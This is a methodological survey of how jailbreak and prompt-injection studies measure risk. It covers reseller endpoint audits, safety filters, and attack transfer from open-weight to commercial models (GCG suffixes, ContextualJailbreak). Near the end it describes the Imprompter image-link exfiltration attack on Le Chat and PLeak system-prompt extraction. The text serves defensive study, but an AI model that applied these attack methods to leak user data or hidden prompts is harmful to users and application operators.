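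An audit between September and December 2025 covered eight models at each of three resellers, 24 endpoints in all. Its main tool was LLMmap, which sends a model a fixed set of questions and finds the most similar model in a database of known answers. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. One advertised as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, so a researcher who used it to compare a closed model with an open-weight one may have tested two open-weight models.

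The eleven mismatches don't show that nearly half of the endpoints were fraudulent. Only four matched another developer's model. Another four matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to supply. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, yet they scored only 2 to 8 points below the official service on a hard mathematics test. A model that small is very unlikely to score so high, so LLMmap may have just returned the nearest entry in its database. On six endpoints that the researchers built themselves, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions, but those endpoints covered only three kinds of substitution. Zhang and colleagues say that a match supports a claim about the underlying model but doesn't prove it.

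The evidence for differences in behaviour is stronger. All three resellers' versions of Gemini-2.5-flash matched the right model, but they answered about 37% of a set of medical exam questions correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the resellers had reduced or switched off the model's reasoning to save money. If so, users would be getting a different system even if the model's name and weights were correct.

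Safety results also differed between the official APIs and the resellers. On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, an attack that reverses the order of all the characters in a sentence gave Gemini-2.5-flash a harmfulness score of 0.90 through Google and 0.67 to 0.68 through the resellers. A study that used any of these resellers would have made Gemini look safer than it was. Under a different attack, GPT-5-mini scored 0.04 through one reseller and 0.02 through the official API. With so few requests and such low scores, that difference could be chance.

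Four of the 17 resellers had closed by the time the audit appeared, so nobody can rerun experiments that depended on them or find out which models they served.

### What a service adds

A faithful copy of the weights can also behave differently as part of a service. Filters may block a request before it reaches the model, or delete an answer before it reaches the customer. Customers usually can't see the operator's system prompt, which can have a large effect. For example, removing the system message from Llama-3.1-8B lowered one attack's success rate by 30 points. A service may also route requests for one listed model to different machines, configurations or models. Zhang and colleagues saw possible signs of this in resellers' response times, which varied more than twice as much as the official service's in about a third of their comparisons.

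Operators also control who uses a service and how often. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists checking customers' identities, monitoring for misuse and enforcing usage rules among the measures available to companies that run their own models. People who download a model can switch off any filter that came with it, and no one monitors what they do.

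Limits on use can sharply reduce an attacker's chance of success. Suppose 4% of attempts get past both the model and its filters. With ten independent tries, the attacker has about a 34% chance of at least one success. If the operator closes the account after three failures, the chance falls to 12% with the same model and filters. An attacker who can easily open new accounts regains most of the difference. A local copy has no such limits, so an attack such as Best-of-N can make thousands of tries.

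Updates also complicate audits of hosted models. In April 2025, outsiders found that a new version of GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month and which the company cannot recall. Quick repairs protect users, but an unannounced update may also stop a published attack from working or cause a published defence to fail.

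Regular measurements can show that a hosted model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly requests a single token from a service and tracks the probabilities returned. The test can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. It works only where the service returns probabilities, and it doesn't show whether a change affected refusals. A researcher could run it before and after a week of attacks to check that the model stayed the same.

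### How much a filter helps

The simplest case has one model and one filter. An attack succeeds only if the model complies and the filter then fails to block the exchange:

success rate of the whole system = P(model complies) × P(filter misses, given that the model complies)

If the model complies with 40% of attacks and the filter catches 90% of those, the system's attack success rate is 0.4 × 0.1, or 4%. A study of the model alone would report 40%.

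The calculation depends on which attacks the 90% figure is based on. A filter's developer may well measure it on a general collection of attacks, including many that the model would have refused anyway. The table shows two filters that each block 900 of the same 1,000 attacks.

| Model's response | Attacks | Blocked by filter A | Blocked by filter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 600 | 540 | 600 |
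| Complies | 400 | 360 | 300 |
| All attacks | 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Harmful answers that reach the attacker | | 40 (4%) | 100 (10%) |

Filter B lets through two and a half times as many harmful answers as filter A because every attack that B misses also defeats the model. If all we know about a filter is that it blocks 90% of attacks, the success rate of attacks on the whole system could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

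Real filters could easily resemble filter B. A crude request for bomb-making instructions is easy for both the model and the filter to detect, while a disguise that gets a request past one may also get it past the other, especially if both were trained on similar examples. The opposite can also happen, as when an attack written in code gets past the model but produces an answer in plain English, which an output filter would catch. Researchers can find out which is happening by running the filter on saved exchanges in which the model complied. The resulting catch rate holds only for attackers who don't adapt, because someone who can see that a filter is blocking them will look for a prompt that gets past both.

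### Scores that combine a model and its service

When an attack succeeds 4% of the time in a test of a closed model, the model itself may have refused 96% of attempts, or it may have refused 60% while a filter blocked another 36%. Published benchmarks seldom distinguish between these cases.

In *TeleAI-Safety*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) attacked nine closed and five open-weight models with 342 harmful requests. The open-weight models included Llama-3.1-8B and two small Qwen models. When they examined the answers, they found that some attacks on closed models had failed because the requests triggered the services' content moderation. They give this as the reason open-weight models typically did worse, but don't report how many attacks the moderation stopped.

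The overall gap is modest, with attack success rates averaging 32% across the closed models and 42% across the open-weight models. The researchers used 19 attacks on the open-weight models and only 15 of those on the closed ones. On the 15 shared attacks, the open-weight average falls to 40%. Llama-3.1-8B's rate on those attacks is 30%, lower than the rates of six of the nine closed models. Moderation clearly blocked some attacks, but it didn't generally make closed services safer than a small downloaded Llama. Filters, better training or the age of the models could explain the remaining gap, and only a count of blocked requests for each service could separate these explanations.

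The strength of safeguards can vary greatly between closed services. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, estimated what it would cost an attacker to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four of them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. No single correction could therefore turn a success rate measured on a local model into an estimate for commercial services in general.

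The most recent large comparison, Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026), deliberately treats open-weight and closed models differently. Testers ran open-weight models locally without safety classifiers and reached closed models through their developers' own services. The report introduced a Safety Index, which covered 56 models at launch. The index combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. Without the second measure, a model that refused everything would rank first.

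This rule exists because the index simulates a motivated attacker. Someone who wants help with a crime and has downloaded a Qwen model has no reason to run a filter alongside it, but can't remove the filters from a closed service. The comparison is fair for that attacker, but it doesn't measure how well the developers trained their models. The model in the earlier example complies with 40% of attacks, and its filter catches 90% of those. Testers would find 4% compliance if its developer sold access only through the filtered service, but 40% if the developer also published the weights.

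For open-weight models, the index may even understate the danger from such an attacker, because it removes the filters but apparently leaves the model's trained refusals in place. A motivated attacker could remove those too with a little fine-tuning.

The index probably overstates the risk for a company that runs Llama or Mistral behind its own filters. Attackers can't switch those filters off, whether they are customers trying to jailbreak the company's assistant or strangers hiding instructions in a web page it reads. The company needs to know how often its own copy of the model complies with attacks, and how often its filter catches the attacks that succeed against the model. At best, the index provides an estimate of the model's compliance rate.

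## Transfer experiments from open-weight to commercial models

An attack's success rate on an open-weight model describes only that model. To test whether the attack also works on a commercial model, researchers can develop it on an open-weight model (the source) and then send it unchanged to a closed one (the target). Real attackers have a reason to work the same way, because their failed attempts then happen on their own computers, where no provider can see them or close their accounts.

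### Measuring transfer

Suppose researchers develop 100 attacks on a Llama model, and 60 of them work on it. They send those 60 to a commercial assistant, and 30 work there too. Two different rates describe this result:

conditional transfer rate = attacks that work on both ÷ attacks that work on the source = 30 ÷ 60 = 50%

overall transfer rate = attacks that work on both ÷ all attacks developed = 30 ÷ 100 = 30%

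A paper could use "transfer rate" to mean either the conditional rate, which is the share of attacks that work on the source model that also work on the target, or the overall rate, which is the share of all attacks tried that work on both. The conditional rate shows how dangerous a working jailbreak is to other models, while the overall rate is closer to what an attacker gets for their effort. The two can differ widely when the source is hard to break. If only ten of 100 attacks work on the source and eight of those transfer, the conditional rate is 80% and the overall rate is 8%.

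Neither rate shows that the attack made the difference, because the assistant might have answered some of the requests anyway. Researchers therefore need to send it the plain requests as a baseline, with the same settings and judge. If it answers 12 of the 60 plain requests, the attack's gain is 50% − 20%, or 30 percentage points.

### The 2023 results

*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known transfer results. The researchers used GCG, their gradient-based search, to find suffixes, strings of mostly meaningless text that an attacker adds to a harmful request. They optimised two suffixes on two sizes of Vicuna and a third on the same Vicunas plus two sizes of Guanaco, using 25 requests at once for each suffix. Vicuna and Guanaco are both derived from Llama. They then tried the suffixes on five commercial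 models with 388 test requests.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Request, with an instruction to begin by agreeing | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 31.7% |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
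| Any of four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

The last row contains the figures people usually quote. It uses the most generous count, in which an attack succeeds if any of the three suffixes works, or a fourth made by joining them together. For PaLM-2, the researchers also checked eight answers per prompt, which gave the attack up to 32 chances to succeed on each request. A single suffix got GPT-4 to comply with about a third of the requests, compared with 8% without a suffix.

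The best choice of source models depended on the target. The suffix optimised on both Vicuna and Guanaco did far better on Claude 1 than those optimised on Vicuna alone, but slightly worse on GPT-4. Longer optimisation didn't always improve transfer. During one 500-step run, success on the commercial models rose in the first half and then began to fall, while the loss on the source models levelled off. The suffix had apparently begun to overfit to the source models.

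Zou and colleagues told the companies about the attacks before publication and expected their examples to stop working. Anyone who repeats the experiment on a commercial service is therefore also testing whatever the company did in response.

### Repeating the experiment on more models

In *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal*, Meade, Patel and Reddy (2024) used 13 open-weight models to test many readers' conclusion that a suffix found on one model would work on nearly any other. Their "triggers" are suffixes of the same kind, not backdoor triggers. They optimised three suffixes on each of three earlier combinations of source models and reported the gain over the plain requests. They set negative gains to zero, which slightly favours the attack.

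The test also favoured the attack because it used the same 25 requests that the researchers had optimised the suffixes on. Even so, the average gain was zero on Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and one version of Starling. In a further experiment, suffixes optimised on Llama 2 7B failed on Llama 2 13B, and vice versa, even though the two models come from the same developer and generation.

Some of these failures came from the search rather than from transfer, because the search often didn't find a suffix that worked even on the source model. Suffixes optimised on Llama 2 13B gained an average of only 4 points on that model. Of three suffixes optimised on both Llama 2 models, two got no harmful answers from either. A transfer rate conditional on success against the source model is meaningless when no attack succeeds there. The study shows that GCG doesn't reliably produce a transferable suffix, but Meade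 and colleagues note that such suffixes may still exist.

A later study also tested the adversarial suffixes on two closed models. They transferred to GPT-3.5, as in the original study, but hardly at all to GPT-4. The later study puts little weight on either result because OpenAI might have patched the models and outsiders can't see the filters and system prompts.

Among the open-weight models, those that resisted attacks best had gone through preference training, which rewards preferred answers over rejected ones. Models that had learned to refuse only by imitating examples, such as Vicuna, were much easier to break. An attack's success on Vicuna is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a more thoroughly trained model.

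### What a working suffix does to a model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for measurable properties that predict which suffixes will transfer. They used 100 harmful requests and four models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-13B. On each model they ran GCG 100 times per request, which gave 10,000 suffixes, and tried every suffix on the 99 requests it wasn't made for. Some suffixes failed on their own request but worked on others, so researchers who discard every suffix that fails at first will miss some that work elsewhere.

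The best predictor was how far a suffix pushed the model's activations away from its refusal direction:

push = a₀ · r − a₁ · r

The push is how far adding the suffix to a request moves the model's activations away from the refusal direction. When the push was one standard deviation larger, the odds that the suffix worked were 3.6 times as high on Llama 3.2 and 35 times as high on Llama 2, with the other two models in between. Similarity in meaning between two requests only weakly predicted whether a suffix for one would work on the other.

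These are correlations, but a small experiment suggests that the push causes some of the successes. Ball and colleagues changed GCG so that it also favoured suffixes with a larger push. The best of six settings raised success on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1% of 40,000 combinations of suffix and request, while two others lowered it.

This work mostly studies how suffixes transfer between requests on a single model. The researchers tested transfer between models only with Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5, and they tested no closed models. Suffixes from Llama worked on Qwen more often than the reverse. The push also predicted success from Llama to Qwen, but there were too few successes from Qwen to Llama to analyse.

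### Attacks found on Llama, Qwen and Mistral models

A later study, *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026), found a similar advantage for Llama with commercial targets. It tested an attack on systems in which a model writes several candidate answers and a selection method picks one. In one method, a second model, called a reward model, chose the best of eight answers. The other was a tree search, which repeatedly criticises and revises answers. The attack looks for prompts that make the candidates harmful and alike, so that the selection method has little else to choose from. The table shows the attack's success on the source models, using 520 harmful requests.

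| Source model | Success with best of eight | Success with tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.6% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.6% | 98.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5% | 96.7% |

The researchers then sent the successful prompts to five closed models: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3-mini and GPT-4.1. Prompts found on Llama had a higher average success rate on these models than prompts found on Qwen or Mistral. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the easiest target and o3-mini the hardest. The highest success rate against o3-mini was 34%, for prompts found on Llama with the best-of-eight system.

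These rates count only prompts that had already succeeded on the source model, which makes Llama look like a better source than it is. The attack worked on only 46.5% of the requests to Llama, so transferring 34% of the successful prompts amounts to about 16% of all requests. Nearly every request succeeded on Qwen, so its prompts would match that overall figure with a conditional rate of just 16%. The Llama prompts may also cover easier requests, since they exclude those on which the attack failed.

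However, easier requests can't fully explain the result, because with the tree search the attack succeeded on almost every request for all four source models, and the Llama prompts still transferred best. Nahin and colleagues argue that a resistant source forces the search to find stronger prompts, whereas weak ones already work on Qwen and Mistral. This is plausible, but the experiment can't establish it with four source models that differ in developer, size and age.

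### ContextualJailbreak and the difference between providers

The newest test, *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026), covers more recent commercial models. The attack consists of an invented earlier conversation, including the assistant's side, followed by the harmful request. An automated search tries up to 100 versions per request. A judge model scores each answer from 0 to 5, where 0 is a refusal, 4 is a nearly complete answer and 5 is a fully harmful one.

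The researchers ran the search on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B with 50 requests. They then took 40 attacks that had scored 5 against that model and sent them unchanged to five closed models.

| Closed model | Attacks scoring 4 or 5 | Attacks scoring 5 | Attacks scoring 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 (90%) | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 28 (70%) | 7 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28 (70%) | 9 | 2 |
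| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7 (17.5%) | 3 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 (15%) | 2 | 25 |

These rates cover only attacks that received the highest score, 5, on the source model. The search reached that score on 36 of the 50 requests, so some of the 40 attacks must share a request. The replayed attacks therefore succeeded on at most 36 of the 50 requests (72%) on GPT-4o-mini and at most 7 (14%) on Claude Opus. The answers were also less harmful than on the source model. Only 11 of the 40 attacks scored 5 again on GPT-4o-mini.

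Forty attacks are enough to show that the providers differ. If the attacks are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 55% to 82% for GPT-5 and Gemini, and 9% to 32% for Claude Opus. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues attribute the difference to Anthropic's alignment training, but a filter may have produced some of the refusals.

The choice of source model may also have favored Anthropic's models in the comparison. OpenAI developed gpt-oss-120B as well as GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, so attacks found on gpt-oss-120B may exploit behaviors that OpenAI's models share. The 70% result on Gemini shows that attacks can also transfer to another developer's model. Still, a fairer comparison of providers would use several source models or search for attacks on each closed model directly.

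Another concern is that the same model, gpt-oss-120B, was the source of the attacks, guided the search for them and judged the final answers. An attack that exploited its mistakes as a judge would have had a good chance of being among the 40. The researchers leave human checks to future work. Misjudged answers could shift all five rates, though they would have to be very common to explain the gap between Claude and the other models.

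The study's baseline also depended heavily on how the request was worded. gpt-oss-120B gave no seriously harmful answers to the plain requests. When the researchers sent only the last message of their attacks, without the invented conversation, 48% of the answers scored 4 or 5. The search had presumably made that message more persuasive too. The conversation therefore seems to account for all of the attack's success when compared with the plain requests, but only about half when compared with the last message alone. The researchers tested this only on open-weight models, so the conversation's contribution on closed models is unknown.

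### Why attacks transfer

Two models have different weights and internal values, so it isn't obvious why one string of text should defeat both. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, begin with a simplified case. One model turns an input x into internal values φ(x) and combines them using weights w. A second model computes the same output from transformed internal values, where Q is an invertible matrix:

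first model: f(x) = w · φ(x)

second model: f(x) = (Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x))

The transformations cancel, so both models always give the same output for the same input. An attack that changes x must therefore affect them equally. An attack that adds δ to the internal values changes the first model's output by w · δ but the second's by w · Qδ. If Q is a random rotation and δ is the best attack on the first model, the average size of its effect on the second, as a fraction of the original effect, is about

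√(2 / (πH))

where H is the number of internal values. With 4,096 of them, a typical number for a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters, that is 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the defender as the attacker.

Experiments with real models broadly agree with the theory. Gupta and colleagues optimised "soft prompts", which are strings of numbers fed straight into a model in place of words, on eight language models. Soft prompts that worked on the model they were optimised for rarely worked on another. Text suffixes transferred much better, but inconsistently. When the researchers optimised suffixes on two models at a time from a set of 16 that accept both images and text, success on the other 14 ranged from 0 to 100%. The theory explains why text attacks can transfer but can't predict how often they will, because real models don't compute identical functions.

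A natural next guess is that attacks transfer best between models that process text in similar ways. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, tested this on 20 Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they listed the 100 other prompts whose activations were closest to it in a given model. They then compared the lists from two models:

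similarity = neighbours on both lists ÷ neighbours on either list

If two lists of 100 share 50 entries, their similarity is 50 ÷ 150, or 0.33. The measure uses only harmless prompts, so it doesn't directly depend on how the models refuse.

The researchers also gave every model 10,329 jailbreak prompts and sampled ten answers to each. They checked how well a prompt's average score on one model predicted whether at least one of its ten answers on another model would be harmful. The prediction was always good for very similar models, but sometimes poor for dissimilar ones. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which is mildly encouraging for generalising to commercial models. But a good prediction means only that the strong prompts are the ones that transfer, and there may be few of them.

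Models can also be similar because one was trained on the other's answers. Zou and colleagues suggested this as a reason for their 87% success rate on GPT-3.5, since Vicuna was trained on conversations with ChatGPT. If they were right, that result is better evidence of how attacks transfer from Vicuna to GPT-3.5 than of how they transfer to commercial models in general.

Angell and colleagues tested the idea experimentally. For three pairs of models from different families, they trained a source model on a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, adding some of the source's own refusals so that it wouldn't lose its safeguards. In the pair that changed most, with Gemma-2-27B as the target and Qwen2.5-14B as the source, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to 59. Jailbreaks transferred better after the training in all three pairs, whether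 they came from a fixed collection or from a new search on the retrained source.

This is the best evidence that similarity helps to cause transfer, since the researchers changed the similarity themselves. However, all three targets were open-weight models, so the experiment does not show that the method works on a commercial one. If it did, it would be hard to prevent, because the training used no harmful answers from the target and a provider looking for suspicious requests would have seen only ordinary questions.

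Transfer results between open-weight models in the ContextualJailbreak study also help separate the effect of similarity between source and target from the effect of the source model's strength. The table shows the percentage of replayed attacks that scored 4 or 5. The last row shows the percentage of requests for which a search run directly on the target reached a score of 4 or 5.

| Source of the attack | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3.1 70B | gpt-oss-20B | gpt-oss-120B |
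|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | – | 64% | 16% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92% | – | 8% | 6% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 70% | – | 24% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 70% | 46% | 72% | – |
| Direct search | 100% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that attacks found on harder models tend to work on easier ones, and they recommend large open-weight models as sources. Their figures support an explanation based on model family at least as well. gpt-oss-120B was the hardest model to break, but its attacks did worse on Qwen and Llama than attacks from either of the other two sources. They did best only on gpt-oss-20B, a smaller model from the same family, which was also the best source of attacks on gpt-oss-120B. Model family seems to matter more here than the strength of the source, which makes the Llama results of Nahin and colleagues harder to generalise.

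Some attacks don't seem to depend on their source model. In a test described in *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025), researchers replayed multi-turn attacks, including the source model's replies, on other models. They found no notable difference in success between the source model and the others. Attacks that rely on ordinary-looking conversation may depend less on one model's peculiarities than strings of gibberish do.

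### What a failed transfer leaves open

One successful transfer is enough to show that a model has a weakness, but a failed transfer doesn't show that the model is safe, because other attacks might work, including some that nobody has invented yet. Even the low rate for Claude Opus includes three attacks that scored 5. If a human reader confirmed that one of those answers was harmful, and that the model refused the plain request, this would show a real weakness in that version of the service.

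When transferred attacks fail, a model can look more secure than it is, as the results for gpt-oss-120B show. Only 2% of the attacks found on Qwen3-8B and 6% of those found on Llama 3.1 70B worked on it, but a search run directly against gpt-oss-120B broke it on 90% of the requests. The search allowed up to 100 tries per request, so the comparison is uneven, but it succeeded on 40% of the requests within ten tries.

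In 2023, Zou and colleagues' suffixes broke Claude 2 on only 2.1% of requests, but the researchers got a harmful answer from it by combining a suffix with a short word game. They noticed that Claude's chat website seemed to filter requests before they reached the model, while the API did not. For GPT-3.5, one researcher spent up to 30 seconds rewording each failed request, and almost all of them then worked. Attackers can make such changes, which transfer experiments exclude by design.

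If all 40 attacks on a model had failed, the usual 95% upper limit for their true success rate would be about 7%. Even with a larger sample, that limit would apply only to attacks found by the same method on the same source model, not to attacks found by a search that could see the target's own answers.

### Testing a defence on another model

A defence tested on Llama may also succeed only because of something specific to Llama. The systems that Nahin and colleagues attacked generate eight candidate answers, so a natural defence is to choose among them with a reward model trained to favour safe answers. They tried two such models, called DeBERTa and ToxiGuardRail here. The table gives the attack success rates.

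| Model | General reward model | DeBERTa | ToxiGuardRail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.5% | 27.0% | 30.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 92.6% | 86.8% | 95.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 97.6% | 97.0% | 97.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.5% | 98.6% | 98.8% |

The defence stops more than a third of successful attacks on Llama but almost none on Mistral and Qwen. On Gemma, slightly more attacks succeeded with one of the two reward models. A study that tested only Llama could therefore have overstated how well the defence works on other models.

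The likely reason is that a reward model can only choose from the answers it gets. If each of eight answers has an independent 50% chance of being harmful, at least one is safe 99.6% of the time. If the chance is 99%, all eight are harmful 92% of the time, which leaves even a perfect reward model with no safe answer to pick. The defence works only when the underlying model already refuses fairly often, and this attack makes it less effective by making the answers more alike.

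Copying a well-defended model's answers doesn't necessarily copy its defences. Meade and colleagues trained the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers from Meta's own chat version. On five sets of plain harmful requests, the copy gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time on average and the original never did, so ordinary tests would have shown almost no difference in safety. But the copy learned to refuse only from examples, and the researchers found models trained that way highly susceptible to adversarial suffixes as a group.

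A new test of a defence also needs new attacks, developed against the defended model. Using attacks developed before the defence was in place is a transfer experiment from the undefended model to the defended one, so their failure is weak evidence that the defence works. For example, the defence that Chen and colleagues trained into Llama-3.3-70B stopped nearly all fixed attacks but far fewer of those found by a gradient search on the defended weights. On a closed model, only the developer can run that search, and the developer can also install the defence.

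## Simulated applications and agents compared with live ones

Most jailbreak tests end when the model answers, because the answer is what the attacker wanted. Many prompt injections succeed only if software then acts on the model's output. For example, if a model writes an instruction to email a customer's address to a stranger, nothing leaks until software sends the email. To test these attacks, researchers need an agent, a model connected to tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a database. They can build one around an open-weight model on their own machines or attack an existing product. Two studies from 2024 did both, and their results show which parts of a simulation can mislead.

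### Building a simulated application

To simulate the shop assistant that answers questions about parcels, a researcher loads a Llama or Qwen checkpoint and writes a system prompt like the one a real shop might use. The researcher then gives the model descriptions of a few tools, perhaps for looking up orders, reading product reviews and sending email. These are usually mock tools, small functions that return prepared text without touching a real database or mail server.

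A program called the runtime connects the model to the tools. *Imprompter* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model requests a tool by writing a call in a fixed syntax, which differs between developers. The runtime scans the model's output for that syntax. When it finds a call, it pauses the model, runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input and lets the model continue, all out of the user's view.

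Next the researcher plants the data, such as an invented customer and address, and a product review that contains a hidden instruction. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025), a study of how reliably agents use tools, describes cutting off records of tool use partway through a task and inserting an attack into a tool's response. The attack then always arrives at a known point, so the researchers don't have to wait for the agent to come across it.

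The last part is a rule for deciding whether an attack succeeded. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) scores an attack by the number of test questions for which the model names the attacker's chosen tool, which a program can count without a judge model. For the shop, the rule might be that the customer's address appears in an email to anyone except the customer.

In a simulation, the researcher sets the checkpoint, the tools and what each tool may do. They can then change one of these, for example by letting the email tool write only to the customer, and repeat the same attacks. But they also have to invent the users, documents and defences. Real customers ask muddled questions, and a real shop may have filters that outsiders don't know about. The shop's application may also share a server with other companies' applications, which can leak information through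 response times.

For an attack that steals data through a tool, three things have to happen:

P(data reaches the attacker) = P(model reads the attack) × P(model writes a working call, given that it reads the attack) × P(application carries out the call, given that the model writes it)

Planting the attack sets the first probability to 1. If the mock tools accept every call, the last probability is also 1. The simulation then measures only the middle probability, and its attack success rate is an upper bound on the whole attack's success rate against an application with the same model, prompts and data.

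### Imprompter and Le Chat

Fu and colleagues designed an attack on users of chat assistants. The attacker publishes a string of gibberish and claims that it is, for example, a good prompt for polishing cover letters. If a user pastes it in, the assistant picks out details from the conversation and writes an image link with those details in its address. The chat interface loads the image automatically, which sends the details to the attacker's server. The image is one transparent pixel, so the user sees an empty reply.

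Fu and colleagues found the gibberish with an extension of GCG, so they needed a model's weights. They looked for commercial products that could load web addresses and whose developers had published a similar model small enough for the researchers' hardware. Mistral's assistant Le Chat and the Chinese assistant ChatGLM qualified. The researchers developed the attacks on Mistral-Nemo, which has 12 billion parameters, and GLM-4-9B. They didn't know the exact weights behind either product.

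One version of the attack steals keywords from any conversation, and another steals personal details. The researchers tested the keyword version on 100 conversations that people had with ChatGPT and later shared. They tested the personal-details version on 25 conversations about job and visa applications, with invented details in place of redacted ones. In the table, a link is correct if its syntax would make the interface load the attacker's address. Precision is the share of terms in the link that came from the conversation or, for the personal-details version, were personal details.

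| Attack | Correct links, local | Correct links, live | Precision, local | Precision, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords, Le Chat | 90.0% | 84.7% | 87.2% | 70.1% |
| Keywords, ChatGLM | 89.6% | 99.0% | 77.1% | 62.5% |
| Personal details, Le Chat | 100% | 100% | 79.8% | 70.4% |
| Personal details, ChatGLM, prompt A | 92.0% | 96.0% | 48.1% | 0.0% |
| Personal details, ChatGLM, prompt B | 90.1% | 92.0% | 39.3% | 34.7% |

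The local tests predicted very well how often the products would write a correct link. For keywords on Le Chat, the 5.3-point drop from local to live is only about 1.1 standard errors. A plain-language version of the personal-details attack produced correct links in 44% of tries live and 40% locally. Gibberish beat plain language by 60 points in the local tests, close to the 56 points measured on Le Chat.

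The contents of the links were worse in live tests. GPT-4o judged that the keywords captured something important from the conversation in 83.7% of local tests but only 66.3% of live ones. Fu and colleagues call the loss insignificant, but the gap is 2.9 standard errors. They suggest it arose because the assistant's replies in their invented training conversations were plain text, while the live products often answered with code blocks, search results and charts. The same mismatch would affect many simulations.

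The abstract reports "a nearly 80% success rate" for the attack on Le Chat in stealing personal details. That matches the 79.8% precision in local tests, but precision in live tests was 70.4%. Even when every link was correct, the links sent to the attacker contained only 41.2% of the personal details in the conversations.

With prompt A, the live ChatGLM product wrote a correct link in 96% of conversations, but none of the links contained any personal details. A study that counted correct links as successes would have reported a nearly perfect attack. Prompt B leaked 63.0% of the personal details on the live product but only 16.8% locally. The two prompts would have looked similar in a test of the local copy alone. Fu and colleagues suspect that ChatGLM ran a much larger and quite different model from GLM-4-9B.

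Each live product allowed about 35 of the test conversations a day, so the researchers tried each conversation once, instead of three times as in the local tests. They also dropped two of the 100 keyword conversations because the products flagged them as harmful.

Meta's assistant didn't qualify for a live test because its runtime removed every web address the model wrote. Fu and colleagues instead built their own agent on Llama-3.1-70B and gave it a tool that could open any address. Their best prompt produced a correct tool call in 81.6% of tries. This result applies to Llama in an application with that tool, not to Meta's assistant, where the last probability in the formula was zero.

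On 9 September 2024, Fu and colleagues told Mistral about the attack on Le Chat. Mistral rated the flaw as medium severity and on 13 September stopped Le Chat from loading images from outside addresses. The researchers confirmed that the fix worked, and Willison (2024) wrote that all chat interfaces should have the same restriction. ChatGLM's developers took longer to respond and had only begun work on a fix when the paper came out.

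Mistral changed the interface but not the published weights, so anyone who repeats the local experiment on the same Nemo checkpoint should still get correct links about 90% of the time, even though the route through Le Chat has been closed for more than two years. The local result is still useful to a company that runs Nemo behind its own chat window, because that window may load any image the model links to.

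### PLeak and hidden system prompts

In *PLeak* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), the attacker wants an application's system prompt, which many developers treat as a trade secret. *PLeak* found that 3,945 of 7,165 applications (55%) on Poe, a platform for applications built on various companies' models, kept their system prompts confidential.

Since the attacker can't see the real prompt, Hui and colleagues practised on stand-ins. They combined an open-weight model with system prompts from public collections and searched for a query q that would make the model repeat whatever prompt came before it. The search minimises this loss:

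L(q) = −Σₛ (1/nₛ) log p(s | s, q)

Here s is a practice system prompt with nₛ tokens, and p is the probability that the model, given s followed by q, replies with s. Dividing by nₛ stops long prompts from dominating the total. The search starts with the first few tokens of each practice prompt and gradually adds the rest, because a model that has begun to repeat a text tends to continue.

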